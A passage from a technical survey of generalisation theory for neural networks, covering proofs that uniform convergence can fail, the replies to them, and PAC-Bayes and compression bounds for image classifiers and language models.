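The Riemannian dimension falls as the networks grow, unlike the parameter count and, at large widths, the spectral-norm measure. This is progress on the criterion about width, although the measured gap shows no clear trend in these networks. In ResNets, a deeper kind of image classifier, the gap on CIFAR-10 shrank with depth, from 0.075 for 20 layers to 0.058 for 110. The Riemannian dimension fell from 8.8 million to 2.6 million over the same range, with a small rise at 32 layers.

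The bounds remain far above 1. The deepest ResNet has an implied bound of about 7, more than a hundred times its generalisation gap, and its Riemannian dimension is larger than its parameter count of 1.7 million. In the MNIST networks of width 4,096, the features entering the later layers occupy only 12 to 59 of the 4,096 directions. But two early layers kept a fixed width of 2,048, and their features occupy 1,009 directions in one and all 2,048 in the other. By the simplified formula, the layer that uses all 2,048 directions contributes about 8.4 million to the sum, enough on its own for a bound of 12.

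Part of the excess may come from Li and Xu's use of products of spectral norms in place of local Lipschitz constants, and sharper estimates would lower the figures. The version of the theorem that holds without further conditions depends on the features over the whole data distribution, which nobody can observe. Computing the bound from the training set alone requires assuming that the features have the same significant directions on the training examples as on fresh data, and Li and Xu leave open when ordinary networks satisfy this assumption.

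## Cases where uniform convergence provably fails, and the replies

A uniform convergence bound can be too large because its class is too large. A class defined by a limit on spectral norms, for example, includes many networks that SGD would never produce, and a smaller class that still contains the trained networks might give a smaller bound. But Nagarajan and Kolter proved that for some learning problems, even the smallest class that uniform convergence can use gives a bound of almost 1, although the trained classifier is almost always right.

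### The smallest class a proof can use

Fix a training algorithm, including any random choices such as the starting weights, and let $f_S$ be the classifier it outputs for the sample $S$. A guarantee with confidence $1-\delta$ may ignore some unlucky samples, provided that their total probability is at most $\delta$. Let $\mathcal S$ be the collection of samples that remain. A proof must cover $f_S$ for every sample in this collection, so the smallest possible class is $\mathcal F_{\mathcal S}=\{f_S:S\in\mathcal S\}$. The tightest algorithm-dependent bound is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which some collection with probability at least $1-\delta$ satisfies

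$$\sup_{S\in\mathcal S}\;\sup_{f\in\mathcal F_{\mathcal S}}\,|\mathrm{err}(f)-\mathrm{err}_S(f)|\le\varepsilon$$

Computing this $\varepsilon$ would require exact knowledge of the algorithm and the data distribution. Practical bounds use less information and larger classes, so bounds from covers or Rademacher complexity cannot be smaller than $\varepsilon$.

The formula compares every classifier in the class with every sample in the collection, not only with the sample that produced it. Under Hoeffding's inequality, each classifier can have its own unlucky samples, but the collection leaves out the same samples for every classifier. If the unlucky samples of different classifiers are scattered across the distribution, leaving out 5% of all samples removes only a few of the unlucky ones.

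### A linear classifier with many noise dimensions

Nagarajan and Kolter's main example uses a weighted sum of the inputs instead of a neural network. Each input has a signal part $x_1$ with a few coordinates and a noise part $x_2$ with $D$ coordinates, where $D$ is much larger than the number of training examples $m$. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The signal part is $x_1=2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$, so it always determines the label. The noise coordinates are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance $32/D$, independent of each other and of the label, so the squared length of $x_2$ is about 32.

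The classifier outputs the sign of $w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$. All weights start at zero, and training makes one pass through the data, with gradient steps of size 1 that increase the label times the output on each example. Because the output is linear in the weights, each example adds $y\,x$ to them, whatever the batch size. Training therefore ends at

$$w_1=2mu,\qquad w_2=\sum_{i=1}^{m}y_i\,x_2^{(i)}$$

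The signal weights point in exactly the right direction, while the noise weights are a record of the noise in the training set.

With $m=100$ and $D=102{,}400$, the signal adds $4m\|u\|^2=4$ to the label times the output on every point. For a training example, the noise adds about 32 more, because $w_2$ contains that example's own noise vector, whose squared length is about 32. The other 99 noise vectors are nearly perpendicular to it, and together they add a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation about 1. For a fresh example, all 100 noise vectors in $w_2$ are nearly perpendicular to the example's noise, so the noise adds only a random amount of about that size.

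| Points | From the signal | From the noise | Label times output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| Fresh examples | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| Training examples with the noise negated | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The classifier gets every training example right. It misclassifies a new example only if the noise falls more than four standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.

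Uniform convergence fails because of the result in the last row of the table. Let $S'$ be the training set $S$ with the sign of every noise vector reversed and the signals and labels unchanged. The classifier trained on $S$ misclassifies all 100 examples in $S'$. But a Gaussian vector and its negation are equally likely, so $S'$ is as probable a sample as $S$.

Let $\mathcal S$ be any collection that contains at least 95% of samples. A random $S$ falls outside it with probability at most 5%, and so does $S'$, which has the same distribution. Both samples are therefore in the collection with probability of about 90% or more. The class then contains $f_S$, whose true error is about 0.00003 and whose error on $S'$ is 1. The tightest bound is therefore at least 0.99997 for any choice of $\mathcal S$.

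The general theorem holds for any $\varepsilon$ and for $\delta$ up to one quarter. If $D$ is at least of the order of both $m\ln(m/\delta)$ and $m\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, the generalisation gap is at most $\varepsilon$ and the tightest bound is at least $1-\varepsilon$. With the constants in the proof, the theorem needs more than a million noise dimensions for $m=100$ and $\delta=0.05$, but the arithmetic above shows the effect with a tenth as many.

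Using margins does not help, because no uniform convergence argument can guarantee that the training loss plus the bound is below one half, whatever the threshold of the ramp loss. Giving each classifier its own bound does not help either, because almost every trained classifier has a negated sample of its own in the collection. A standard bound based on the size of the weights also fails. The weight vector has length 60, and twice the Rademacher complexity divided by the margin is about 1.9, which exceeds the maximum loss of 1. More data would not reduce this number, because the length of the weight vector grows like $\sqrt m$, much as the norms did in the MNIST measurements.

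In this example, the test error unrealistically grows with the number of training examples when $D$ is fixed. Nagarajan and Kolter attribute this to the simplification that training recovers the signal direction exactly. If training had to estimate the $K$ signal weights, the error would gain a term of order $\sqrt{K/m}$, which shrinks with more data and dominates when $D$ is large enough. They also proved that uniform convergence fails for an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and fixed hidden weights, where the number of noise dimensions needs to grow only like $\ln m$.

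### Two spheres and a ReLU network

Real data does not come with separate noise coordinates, so Nagarajan and Kolter also tried a task without them. The inputs have 1,000 dimensions, with one class spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and the other over a concentric sphere of radius 1.1. They used SGD to train a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 100,000 units, with a learning rate of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and the same stopping rule as in their MNIST experiments. As the training set size $m$ grew from 4,096 to 65,536, the test error fell roughly like $1/\sqrt m$.

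Moving every training point straight across to the other sphere and switching its label produced the bad sample. Since each class covers its sphere evenly, the moved set is as likely as the original one. The trained network misclassified every point in it, even with the largest training sets. Plots showed that this happens because the decision boundary bends so far near a training point that the closest point on the other sphere lies on the wrong side. Near fresh points, the boundary usually runs between the two spheres, as it should. The proof for the linear classifier then applies to the network, with the observed misclassification replacing the calculation.

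Nagarajan and Kolter conjectured from these examples that SGD generally gives deep networks a boundary that is simple on a large scale, which makes them generalise, but that has many small irregularities near the training data, which make uniform convergence fail. Bounds for compressed or randomised networks may have succeeded because compression and randomisation smooth out these irregularities.

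There is little evidence for the conjecture beyond the constructed tasks. When the outer sphere had radius 2 instead of 1.1, the network classified both the test data and the moved set perfectly, and the argument no longer applied. The misclassification also weakens if the training set is too large for the network. Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that small irregularities remain even with distant spheres, but give only an informal argument. For photographs, it is not clear what change would turn a training set into an equally likely one that the network misclassifies.

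Nagarajan and Kolter state two limits on their result. It does not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with weight decay. It also applies only to two-sided bounds, which limit how far the true error lies from the training error in either direction. They point out that the existing techniques are all two-sided, including PAC-Bayes bounds for a single network, even where researchers present them as one-sided.

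### Replacing the classifier with a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accepted the counterexample but argued that uniform convergence can still do part of the work. Their idea is to compare the trained predictor $f$ with a surrogate $g$ that depends on less of the sample. With $L$ for the true loss, $L_S$ for the training loss and averages over samples, the gap splits into three parts:

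$$\mathbb E[L(f)-L_S(f)]=\mathbb E[L(f)-L(g)]+\mathbb E[L(g)-L_S(g)]+\mathbb E[L_S(g)-L_S(f)]$$

If the surrogates form a simple enough class, uniform convergence bounds the middle part, which is the surrogate's own generalisation gap. The other two parts measure how much the surrogate's error differs from the original's on fresh data and on the training data, and bounding them requires some other method.

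In the linear example, an obvious surrogate sets the noise weights $w_2$ to zero. Only a few weights remain, so an ordinary bound is enough for the middle part. Nagarajan and Kolter had considered this reduced classifier and concluded that no uniform convergence bound for it can extend to the original. The surrogate argument does not need such an extension, because we can calculate directly how often the noise weights change the predicted label of a fresh example, which is about 3 times in 100,000.

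Negrea and colleagues worked out a cleaner case in which each input has $2d$ binary digits and the label depends on whether more than half of them are ones. Their learner gives the right answer except when a test input is a training input with every digit flipped. Such inputs are extremely rare, so the true error is tiny. But the flipped training inputs are as likely a sample as the originals, and the learner gets all of them wrong, so the two-sided bound is close to 1.

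The surrogate discards the first $k$ digits of every training input and redraws them at random for each prediction. It is now wrong on a flipped training input only if the redrawn digits match the originals, which has probability of about $2^{-k}$. Its true error equals the original learner's on average. For 1,000 training inputs of 100 digits each, Negrea and colleagues' theorem bounds the original learner's gap by about 0.014 if the surrogate discards 20 digits per input, and by about 0.00001 if it discards 30. Discarding a modest part of the training data therefore turns a vacuous bound into a nearly exact one.

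They applied the same idea to linear regression with more features than examples, where the predictor fits noisy labels exactly. For the original predictor, any two-sided bound must exceed 1.5 times the variance of the label noise, which is too large to show that the predictor is close to optimal. Their surrogate is the predictor the same method would produce from noiseless labels. Under suitable conditions on the features, the gap between training and test error shrinks to zero uniformly over these surrogates, and the remaining terms account for the noise.

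This approach is useful for deep networks only if we can find a suitable surrogate. A surrogate that keeps all the information in the sample is just the original predictor, so it doesn't help. If the surrogate uses none of it, there is no generalisation gap, but showing that the surrogate does well on the training data is as hard as the original problem. In each example here, choosing the right surrogate relied on knowing which part of the data was noise, which we can't tell from a set of labelled photographs.

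### Keeping only predictors that fit the sample

Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020), in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, observed that the failure concerns a harmless kind of predictor, since the classifier $f_S$ does badly on $S'$ but well on fresh data. A guarantee only has to rule out the opposite case, a low training error with a high true error. For any algorithm that works, one can take $\mathcal S$ to be the samples on which it works, and a one-sided bound then holds trivially. Nagarajan and Kolter's argument therefore cannot rule out one-sided bounds, but this observation does not help prove such a bound because it assumes that the algorithm works.

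Zhou and colleagues looked for a bound they could prove without this circularity. They studied a regression problem with a few signal features and a very large number of junk features. The label is a weighted sum of the signal features plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$, so no predictor has a true loss below $\sigma^2$. Each junk feature has a tiny variance, and these variances add up to $\lambda$. Because there are more features than examples, many weight vectors fit all the labels exactly, including the noise. Gradient descent started from zero finds the shortest of them, the minimum-norm interpolator.

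This predictor is nearly optimal when $\lambda$ grows with the sample but more slowly than $m$, which is an instance of benign overfitting. The weights on the junk features absorb the label noise in the training set. On a fresh input the junk features take different values, and with enough of them their combined effect averages out. This leaves a mildly regularised regression on the signal features, whose true loss tends to $\sigma^2$ as the sample grows.

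Two-sided uniform convergence fails here as well. Over all weight vectors no longer than the minimum-norm interpolator, the worst gap between training loss and true loss grows without limit as $m$ increases. Over the smallest possible class, it is still at least $3\sigma^2$. The $3\sigma^2$ gap is easiest to see without signal features, when the labels are pure noise. A predictor that fits the same labels on inputs with negated junk features outputs $-y$ on an original example whose label is $y$, so it is off by $2y$. Its average squared error on the original sample is therefore $4\sigma^2$, while its true loss is only about $\sigma^2$.

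The remedy is to let the class depend on the sample by including only weight vectors that have zero training loss on $S$ and length at most $B$. This excludes the predictor from the negated sample, which does not fit $S$. Zhou and colleagues proved that if $B$ is $\alpha$ times the length of the minimum-norm interpolator, the worst true loss in this class tends to exactly $\alpha^2\sigma^2$. For $\alpha=1$ this is the optimal loss $\sigma^2$, and a solution 10% longer than necessary has a loss at most 21% above optimal in the limit. Neither a short weight vector nor a perfect fit is enough by itself to ensure this bound.

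Considering only functions with zero training error dates back to the theory of learning without noise. This approach is harder with noisy labels because the constant multiplying $\sigma^2$ in the bound must be exactly 1. A bound of $2\sigma^2$ would not show that the predictor is near the optimum, and an earlier bound of the right form had a factor of $200{,}000(\ln m)^3$.

Koehler, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators*, extended the result to linear regression with Gaussian inputs of any covariance. With high probability, every weight vector of length at most $B$ that fits the sample exactly satisfies

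$$L(w)\le(1+\gamma)\,\frac{B^2\;\mathbb E\|x\|^2}{m}$$

provided that $B$ is at least the length of the true weight vector $w^*$. The correction $\gamma$ vanishes as $m$ grows. A refined version allows one to set aside a few strong features, such as the signal, and to count only the rest in $\mathbb E\|x\|^2$. Koehler and colleagues also showed that, if the rest consists of enough weak directions, the minimum-norm interpolator has a length of at most about $\|w^*\|+\sigma\sqrt{m/\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the total variance of those directions. Putting the two together gives

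$$L(\hat w)\lesssim\left(\sigma+\|w^*\|\sqrt{\lambda/m}\right)^2$$

Suppose $\sigma=1$, $\|w^*\|=1$ and $\lambda=100$. With 10,000 examples, the length of the weight vector is at most about 11, and the bound is $11^2\times100/10{,}000=1.21$, against an optimum of 1. With a million examples, the length is about 101 and the bound is 1.02. The bound improves even though the weights become about nine times longer, so growing norms alone do not show that a norm-based explanation has failed. These figures leave out the correction terms, whose constants can be as large as 66, so the real guarantee at 10,000 examples is noticeably weaker.

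The general theorem covers other ways of measuring the size of the weights, including the sum of their absolute values, but its proof relies on the inputs being Gaussian. Koehler and colleagues know of no reason the bound would not hold more widely. This line of work has no comparable theorem for networks, whose outputs are not linear in their weights.

*Failures of model-dependent generalization bounds for least-norm interpolation* (Bartlett and Long, 2020) showed that bounds of a commonly proved type must sometimes be very loose for the minimum-norm interpolator. This result does not contradict the bound above. As Koehler and colleagues explain, bounds of the type Bartlett and Long studied may depend on the learned predictor and the sample size, but not on the training error or the noise level. The bound above does use the training error, because it applies only to predictors whose training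 error is zero. Bartlett and Long's result also concerns bounds on the loss in excess of $\sigma^2$, while the new bounds limit the total loss.

### Only margins close to the maximum

One-sided bounds are also limited when they must hold for more than one distribution. Glasgow, Wei and colleagues proved this in *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022) for essentially the same linear problem that Nagarajan and Kolter studied.

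Suppose the data come from one of two distributions, identical except that their signals point in opposite directions, and we don't know which. A useful class must contain the classifiers that training produces under either. Flipping the signal of each example in a training set $S$, while keeping the noise and the labels, gives a typical sample from the opposite distribution. A classifier trained on the flipped sample has the wrong signal weights but the same noise weights as one trained on $S$. On $S$, the label times its output is about $-4+32=28$, so it classifies every example correctly. On fresh examples from the real distribution, the product is about $-4$, and the classifier is almost always wrong. Its true error exceeds its training error by nearly 1, so even a one-sided uniform convergence bound must be nearly 1. Restricting the class to predictors that fit $S$ does not help, because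 this one fits it perfectly.

It does have a smaller margin. The normalised margin is the smallest value, over the training set, of the label times the output divided by the length of the weight vector. The margins below are calculated as if the noise vectors were exactly perpendicular to one another.

| Classifier | Normalised margin on $S$ | True error |
|---|---|---|
| Signal weights only | 0.20 | 0 |
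| Trained on the sample with flipped signals | 0.47 | 0.99997 |
| Noise weights only | 0.57 | 0.5 |
| Trained on $S$ | 0.60 | 0.00003 |

The classifier trained on $S$ has the largest margin of any linear classifier. A classifier that uses only the noise weights, which memorise the training noise, has 94% of that margin but predicts fresh data no better than chance. The last few percent require the signal, so any classifier close enough to the maximum must use some of it. The noise weights contribute almost nothing on fresh data, so even a small amount of signal determines the prediction.

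Glasgow and colleagues turned this into a guarantee that does not use uniform convergence. Scale the problem so that the signal has length 1, and let $d$ be the number of dimensions and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in each. The outcome depends on the ratio $\kappa=m/(d\sigma^2)$, which is one eighth in the example. For any fixed $\kappa$, once $d$ is a large enough multiple of $m$, there is a tolerance such that every classifier whose margin is within that fraction of the maximum has true error at most

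$$e^{-m/(36d\sigma^4)}+e^{-m/8}$$

Uniform convergence fails when $\kappa$ is below 1, and so do classical margin bounds, which have the form $G/\gamma^p$ for some constant $G$, margin $\gamma$ and power $p$. With $p=2$, such a bound must be about 1 at a margin of 0.47, because some classifier with that margin is almost always wrong. The bound is then at least about 0.6 at the maximum margin of 0.60, where the true error is 0.00003.

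They proved a similar theorem for a network with one hidden layer and the activation $\max(0,z)^h$, with $h$ between 1 and 2. The signal takes one of four values, at the ends of two perpendicular lines, and the label is the line it lies on, so no linear classifier can solve the task. Uniform convergence fails when $\kappa$ is below 4, but a near-maximum margin guarantees low error when $\kappa$ is above a smaller threshold, about 1.04 for $h=1.5$. Below that threshold, some networks with almost the maximum margin have a true error of one half. For the ordinary ReLU, $h=1$, both thresholds are 4, so the theorem provides no case in which a near-maximum margin guarantees low error but uniform convergence fails.

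The theorem covers networks whose margin is almost the largest possible, but it does not show that training reaches such a margin. This gap is more serious than it would be for a classical margin bound, because a network that stops slightly short of the maximum can lose the signal altogether. The theorem also requires many more dimensions than examples.

### Bounds that must be accurate for every distribution

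Nagarajan and Kolter fix one algorithm and one distribution, and rule out one method of proof. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, consider bounds proved by any method but require them to be uniformly tight, meaning close to the true error for every training algorithm and every distribution. The title is a reply to Jiang and colleagues, whose measurements had shown that none of the bounds they tested was uniformly tight.

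One theorem covers bounds that depend only on the learned function, the sample and the hypothesis class. Let $d$ be the class's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs its functions can label in every possible way. If $d$ is large and the sample has at most $d/2$ examples, no such bound is accurate to within 1/8 for all algorithms and distributions.

Suppose a network can label 200 images in any way at all, and training it on 100 images drawn from them returns a function $f$ that fits the sample. In one situation, $f$ is the true labelling and the algorithm returns $f$ whenever it fits, so the true error is 0. In the other, the algorithm picked $f$ at random from the many functions that fit, and the labels of the unseen images have nothing to do with $f$. Then $f$ is wrong on about half of the unseen images, which make up at least half of the total, so its true error is about 25% or more.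 A bound computed only from the function and the sample has the same value in both situations, so it is off by about 12.5 points or more in at least one of them. Gastpar and colleagues prove that any such estimate is accurate less than about half the time in at least one of the two situations.

A bound that also depends on the training algorithm could distinguish these situations. If an algorithm returns the same function whatever the data, its training error is an excellent estimate of its true error, by Hoeffding's inequality. But Gastpar and colleagues proved a trade-off for algorithms that learn from the data. If an algorithm does well on a suitable part of a rich class of problems, no bound for that algorithm can be accurate on the whole class.

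The most concrete example uses inputs made of whole numbers from 0 to 10. The true rule multiplies each number by an unknown coefficient, adds the results and takes the remainder after division by 11. Any two different rules of this kind agree on exactly one eleventh of all inputs, so a learned rule is either perfect or wrong on 10 of every 11 inputs. Suppose an algorithm returns a rule from a particular family whenever one fits the training sample, and the family has as many free coefficients as there are training examples. For about 90% of samples, exactly one rule in the family fits, whatever the labels are. If the true rule belongs to the family, the algorithm has found it. If not, the algorithm has found a rule that fits the sample just as well but is wrong on 10 of every 11 inputs. The sample contains hardly any evidence about whether the true rule is in the family, and a complete description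 of the algorithm adds none.

Gastpar and colleagues prove that no estimate can come within 0.45 of the true error with probability greater than 0.6. Tossing a coin to choose between the two possible errors would succeed with probability 0.5. The limit is weaker for parity functions, the rules based on remainders after division by 2, where any estimate is off by at least 0.25 at least 14% of the time. Networks can represent parity functions, and some specially designed architectures provably learn part of the class by SGD, so the trade-off applies to at least some networks.

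These theorems do not show that any particular bound is loose for a particular network and dataset. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that one could dispute whether existing bounds fall under their definitions, or whether uniform tightness matters when anyone can check a bound against held-out data. The second objection has some merit, since explaining why SGD works on photographs does not require a formula that is also accurate for arbitrary labels. But many published bounds do not restrict the distribution or the algorithm, and a valid bound without such restrictions has to cover cases where the network generalises badly, so it overestimates the error in some cases where the network generalises well.

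Gastpar and colleagues see two ways to avoid this problem. We can specify the data distributions for which a bound is meant to be tight, or we can assume enough about the algorithm to rule out the kind of learning that produces the trade-off. The remainder problem illustrates the first approach. If we know that the true rule belongs to the algorithm's preferred family, an estimate of zero error is exactly right for about 90% of samples.

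## Weighting hypotheses instead of counting them: PAC-Bayes and compression bounds

No bound can be accurate for every algorithm and every distribution, but a bound can be tight for the functions training is likely to find and loose for the rest. One way to get such a bound is to keep the union bound but change how it divides the allowed probability of failure among the functions.

### Unequal shares

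The finite-class bound allows a total failure probability of $\delta$ and gives each of the $N$ rules an equal share, $\delta/N$. The proof does not need equal shares. Suppose we choose a weight $P(h)$ for every hypothesis $h$ on a list, which may be infinitely long, so that the weights add up to at most 1. We then allow $h$ to fail with probability $P(h)\,\delta$. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sample flatters $h$ by more than $\varepsilon(h)$ with probability at most $e^{-2m\varepsilon(h)^2}$, so we set

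$$e^{-2m\varepsilon(h)^2}=P(h)\,\delta$$

and solve for $\varepsilon(h)$. The failure probabilities add up to at most $\delta$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis on the list therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{err}(h)\le\mathrm{err}_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)}+\ln\frac1\delta}{2m}}$$

This is the countable-hypothesis bound, and the weights $P$ are its prior. If all the weights equal $1/N$, it reduces to the finite-class bound.

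Suppose the shopper gives a weight of 1/1,000 to the rule "good if softness is above one half" and a weight of $10^{-100}$ to an elaborate rule with islands around single mangoes. For 1,000 mangoes and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty is 0.07 for the simple rule and 0.34 for the elaborate one. Keeping the elaborate rule on the list does not raise the simple rule's penalty.

The bound holds for any prior fixed before seeing the data, even one that gives no weight to the true rule, though a poor prior makes the bound loose. If the shopper could choose the prior later, they could fill in the notebook and then put all the weight on the notebook rule. The formula would then give a penalty of 0.04 for a rule whose true error might be 40%.

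### File size as a prior

A convenient prior for neural networks gives more weight to those that fit in a smaller file. Fix a way of encoding networks as strings of bits such that no string is the beginning of another. If $\ell(h)$ is the length of the code for $h$, the numbers $2^{-\ell(h)}$ add up to at most 1, so they form a valid prior, and $\ln 1/P(h)$ equals $\ell(h)\ln 2$. For 60,000 training examples and $\delta=0.05$, a network compressed to 5,000 bits has a penalty of

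$$\sqrt{\frac{5{,}000\ln 2+\ln 20}{120{,}000}}\approx 0.17$$

An ordinary compressed file can be the beginning of another file. Correcting for this adds about $2\ln\ell(h)$ to the numerator. That is 17 here, which does not change the result to two decimal places.

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. The ideal code length is the Kolmogorov complexity of $h$, the length of the shortest program that produces it. No algorithm can compute this in general, but the size of any file that encodes $h$ is an upper limit on it, up to the small correction above. The architecture, the random starting weights and the decompression program do not count towards the size if we fix them before seeing the data.

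With 60,000 examples, the penalty reaches 1 at about 173,000 bits, or 22 kilobytes. A million parameters of 16 bits each take up 2 megabytes, so a useful guarantee requires compressing such a network more than ninetyfold. This is impossible if the network has memorised random labels. Random labels from ten categories have no pattern, so a file that reproduces them must contain about 3.3 bits per training example. The penalty is then at least $\sqrt{\ln(10)/2}\approx1.07$, however many examples there are. With real labels the file can be much smaller, so file size meets the requirement of Zhang and colleagues that an explanation distinguish real labels from random ones.

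### Averages over many networks

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single hypotheses to probability distributions over them (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, give a standard version that goes back to the computer scientist David McAllester. Fix a prior $P$ before seeing the data, and take a loss between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every distribution $Q$ satisfies

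$$\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}L(h)\le\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}L_S(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{2\sqrt m}{\delta}}{2m}}$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)$, is the average of $\ln\big(Q(h)/P(h)\big)$ over hypotheses drawn from $Q$. It is zero if $Q$ equals $P$, and it grows as $Q$ concentrates on hypotheses that have little weight under $P$. Because the theorem holds for every $Q$ at once, we can choose $Q$ after seeing the data. The guarantee applies to a randomised predictor, which draws new parameters from $Q$ for each prediction.

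A distribution over weights can have a smaller penalty than any single setting in it. Suppose a weight has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely under the prior, and 64 neighbouring values work equally well. Specifying one value takes 10 bits. If $Q$ is spread evenly over the 64 values, its divergence from the prior is $\ln(1{,}024/64)$ nats, or 4 bits. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, describe the difference as bits that we get back. Someone sending the network to a colleague has to pick one of the 64 values anyway, and can use the choice to encode six bits of another message. A weight that works equally well at any value adds nothing to the penalty. Networks at a flat minimum, whose weights can change without raising the loss much, therefore tend to have small penalties.

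### Image classifiers

*Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. The networks were fully connected, had between 326,000 and 2.4 million parameters, and learned to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 on 55,000 MNIST images. After ordinary training by SGD, Dziugaite and Roy ran 200,000 more gradient steps to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound itself. $Q$ was a normal distribution with its own centre and noise level for each weight. The prior was centred on the random starting weights and had the same noise level for every weight. A weight adds nothing to the divergence between $Q$ and the prior if it stays at its starting value and keeps the prior's noise level. It adds more as it moves further away or needs a more precise value.

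For a network with 471,000 parameters, the divergence was 5,144, or about 0.01 per parameter. The bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3% across architectures. They apply to the randomised networks, which had test errors of about 3%, not to the SGD solutions, which had test errors between 1.3% and 1.8%. For a network trained on random labels, the divergence was 201,131 and the bound was vacuous.

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, used standard tools to compress a network trained in the usual way. Their upper bound on the compressed network's ImageNet error was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for random guessing. They described their bounds as far from tight.

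Lotfi and colleagues reduced the file size much further by training only a short list of numbers. Before training, they drew a random matrix that converts this list into changes to all of the network's weights. They then rounded the numbers to a few learned levels and encoded the more common levels with fewer bits. Their best network for MNIST took up 0.38 kilobytes. The table shows their bounds on the true error of the compressed networks. FashionMNIST consists of pictures of clothing, and CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 categories.

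| Dataset | Prior fixed before seeing any data | Prior built from part of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| FashionMNIST | 32.8% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds in the last column are tighter but less informative because their prior is built from part of the training set. That part is used to train a first network, the prior favours networks close to it, and the bound is computed on the remaining examples. This is valid because the prior does not depend on those remaining examples. But the penalty measures only how far the final network is from the first, and Lotfi and colleagues found that this distance was often close to zero. The bound then amounts to checking the first network on held-out data, which shows that it generalises but not why. They therefore consider the middle column more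 useful for explaining generalisation.

The method in the middle column also responds to structure in the data. Lotfi and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, convolutional networks compressed better than fully connected ones with the same number of parameters. Shuffling the pixels removed this advantage, and shuffling the labels raised every bound to 100%.

Newer bounds for image classifiers are tighter but still well above the test error. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports that a classical bound, which uses distributions over weights, is 45.2% for a linear MNIST classifier with 7,850 parameters and becomes vacuous at about 100,000 parameters. The paper instead uses distributions over possible sources of the data, so its penalty does not depend on the number of parameters. Its bounds for convolutional Bayesian networks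 are 8.8% to 9.4%, while their test errors are 0.8% to 1.0%. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best PAC-Bayes bounds for neural networks remain significantly weaker than estimates from held-out data.

### Language models

A language model predicts the next token, a word or a piece of one, from the text before it. Its loss, in bits per token, is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss has no upper limit, because the model can give the actual token a probability close to zero. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) limits the loss on any token by mixing the model's predictions with a small amount of uniform guessing.

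They treated each document as one example, since the tokens within a document are not independent. This left few examples relative to the size of the model, so they had to compress it severely. For a compressed GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the bound was 12.12 bits per token, while uniform guessing gives 15.62. The compressed model had a loss of 10.53 and often produced ungrammatical text. The original model had a loss of only 4.35 on held-out text, but its bound was 70.76.

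Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token as an example instead. Tokens depend on each other, but the differences between each token's loss and its expected value given the preceding text still average out over a long sequence. Counting tokens raises the number of examples to 9 billion for the OpenWebText text collection and 1.2 trillion for Amber. With this much data, they could use ordinary models and simply round the weights after training.

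| Model | Compression | What the guarantee redraws | Bound (bits per token) | Uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million | Restricted training | Whole documents | 12.12 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 124 million | Rounded after training | Next tokens | 7.61 | 15.62 |
| GPT-2, 774 million | Rounded after training | Next tokens | 10.47 | 15.62 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | 2 bits per weight | Next tokens | 4.28 | 14.97 |
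| LLaMA2, 70 billion | 2 bits per weight | Next tokens | 6.39 | 14.97 |

The larger LLaMA2 model has the worse bound because of its size. At 2 bits per weight, the 7-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 billion bits. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the square-root term is about 0.06 for this model and 0.20 for the 70-billion-parameter model, before multiplying by the range of the loss.

These token-level bounds are narrower than the document-level ones. They limit the expected loss if we keep the contexts in the dataset and redraw only the token after each one, so they do not cover new contexts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that the guarantee is still meaningful because most contexts have many plausible next tokens. They also estimated this expected loss for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with the models' accuracy on other tasks.

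In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) studied how such bounds change when the training data grows along with the model. They used Pythia models at checkpoints with about one parameter for every 20 training tokens, the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. Their guarantee also covers redrawn next tokens, for a model with rounded weights and smoothed predictions. In a typical case they work out, the bound exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is 1.44 bits). The model's size contributes about 1.2 nats, the smoothing 0.5, the rounding 0.1, and the variation of the loss between tokens 0.03. Only the rounding and variation terms shrink as the models grow, so most of the gap stays the same at every scale.

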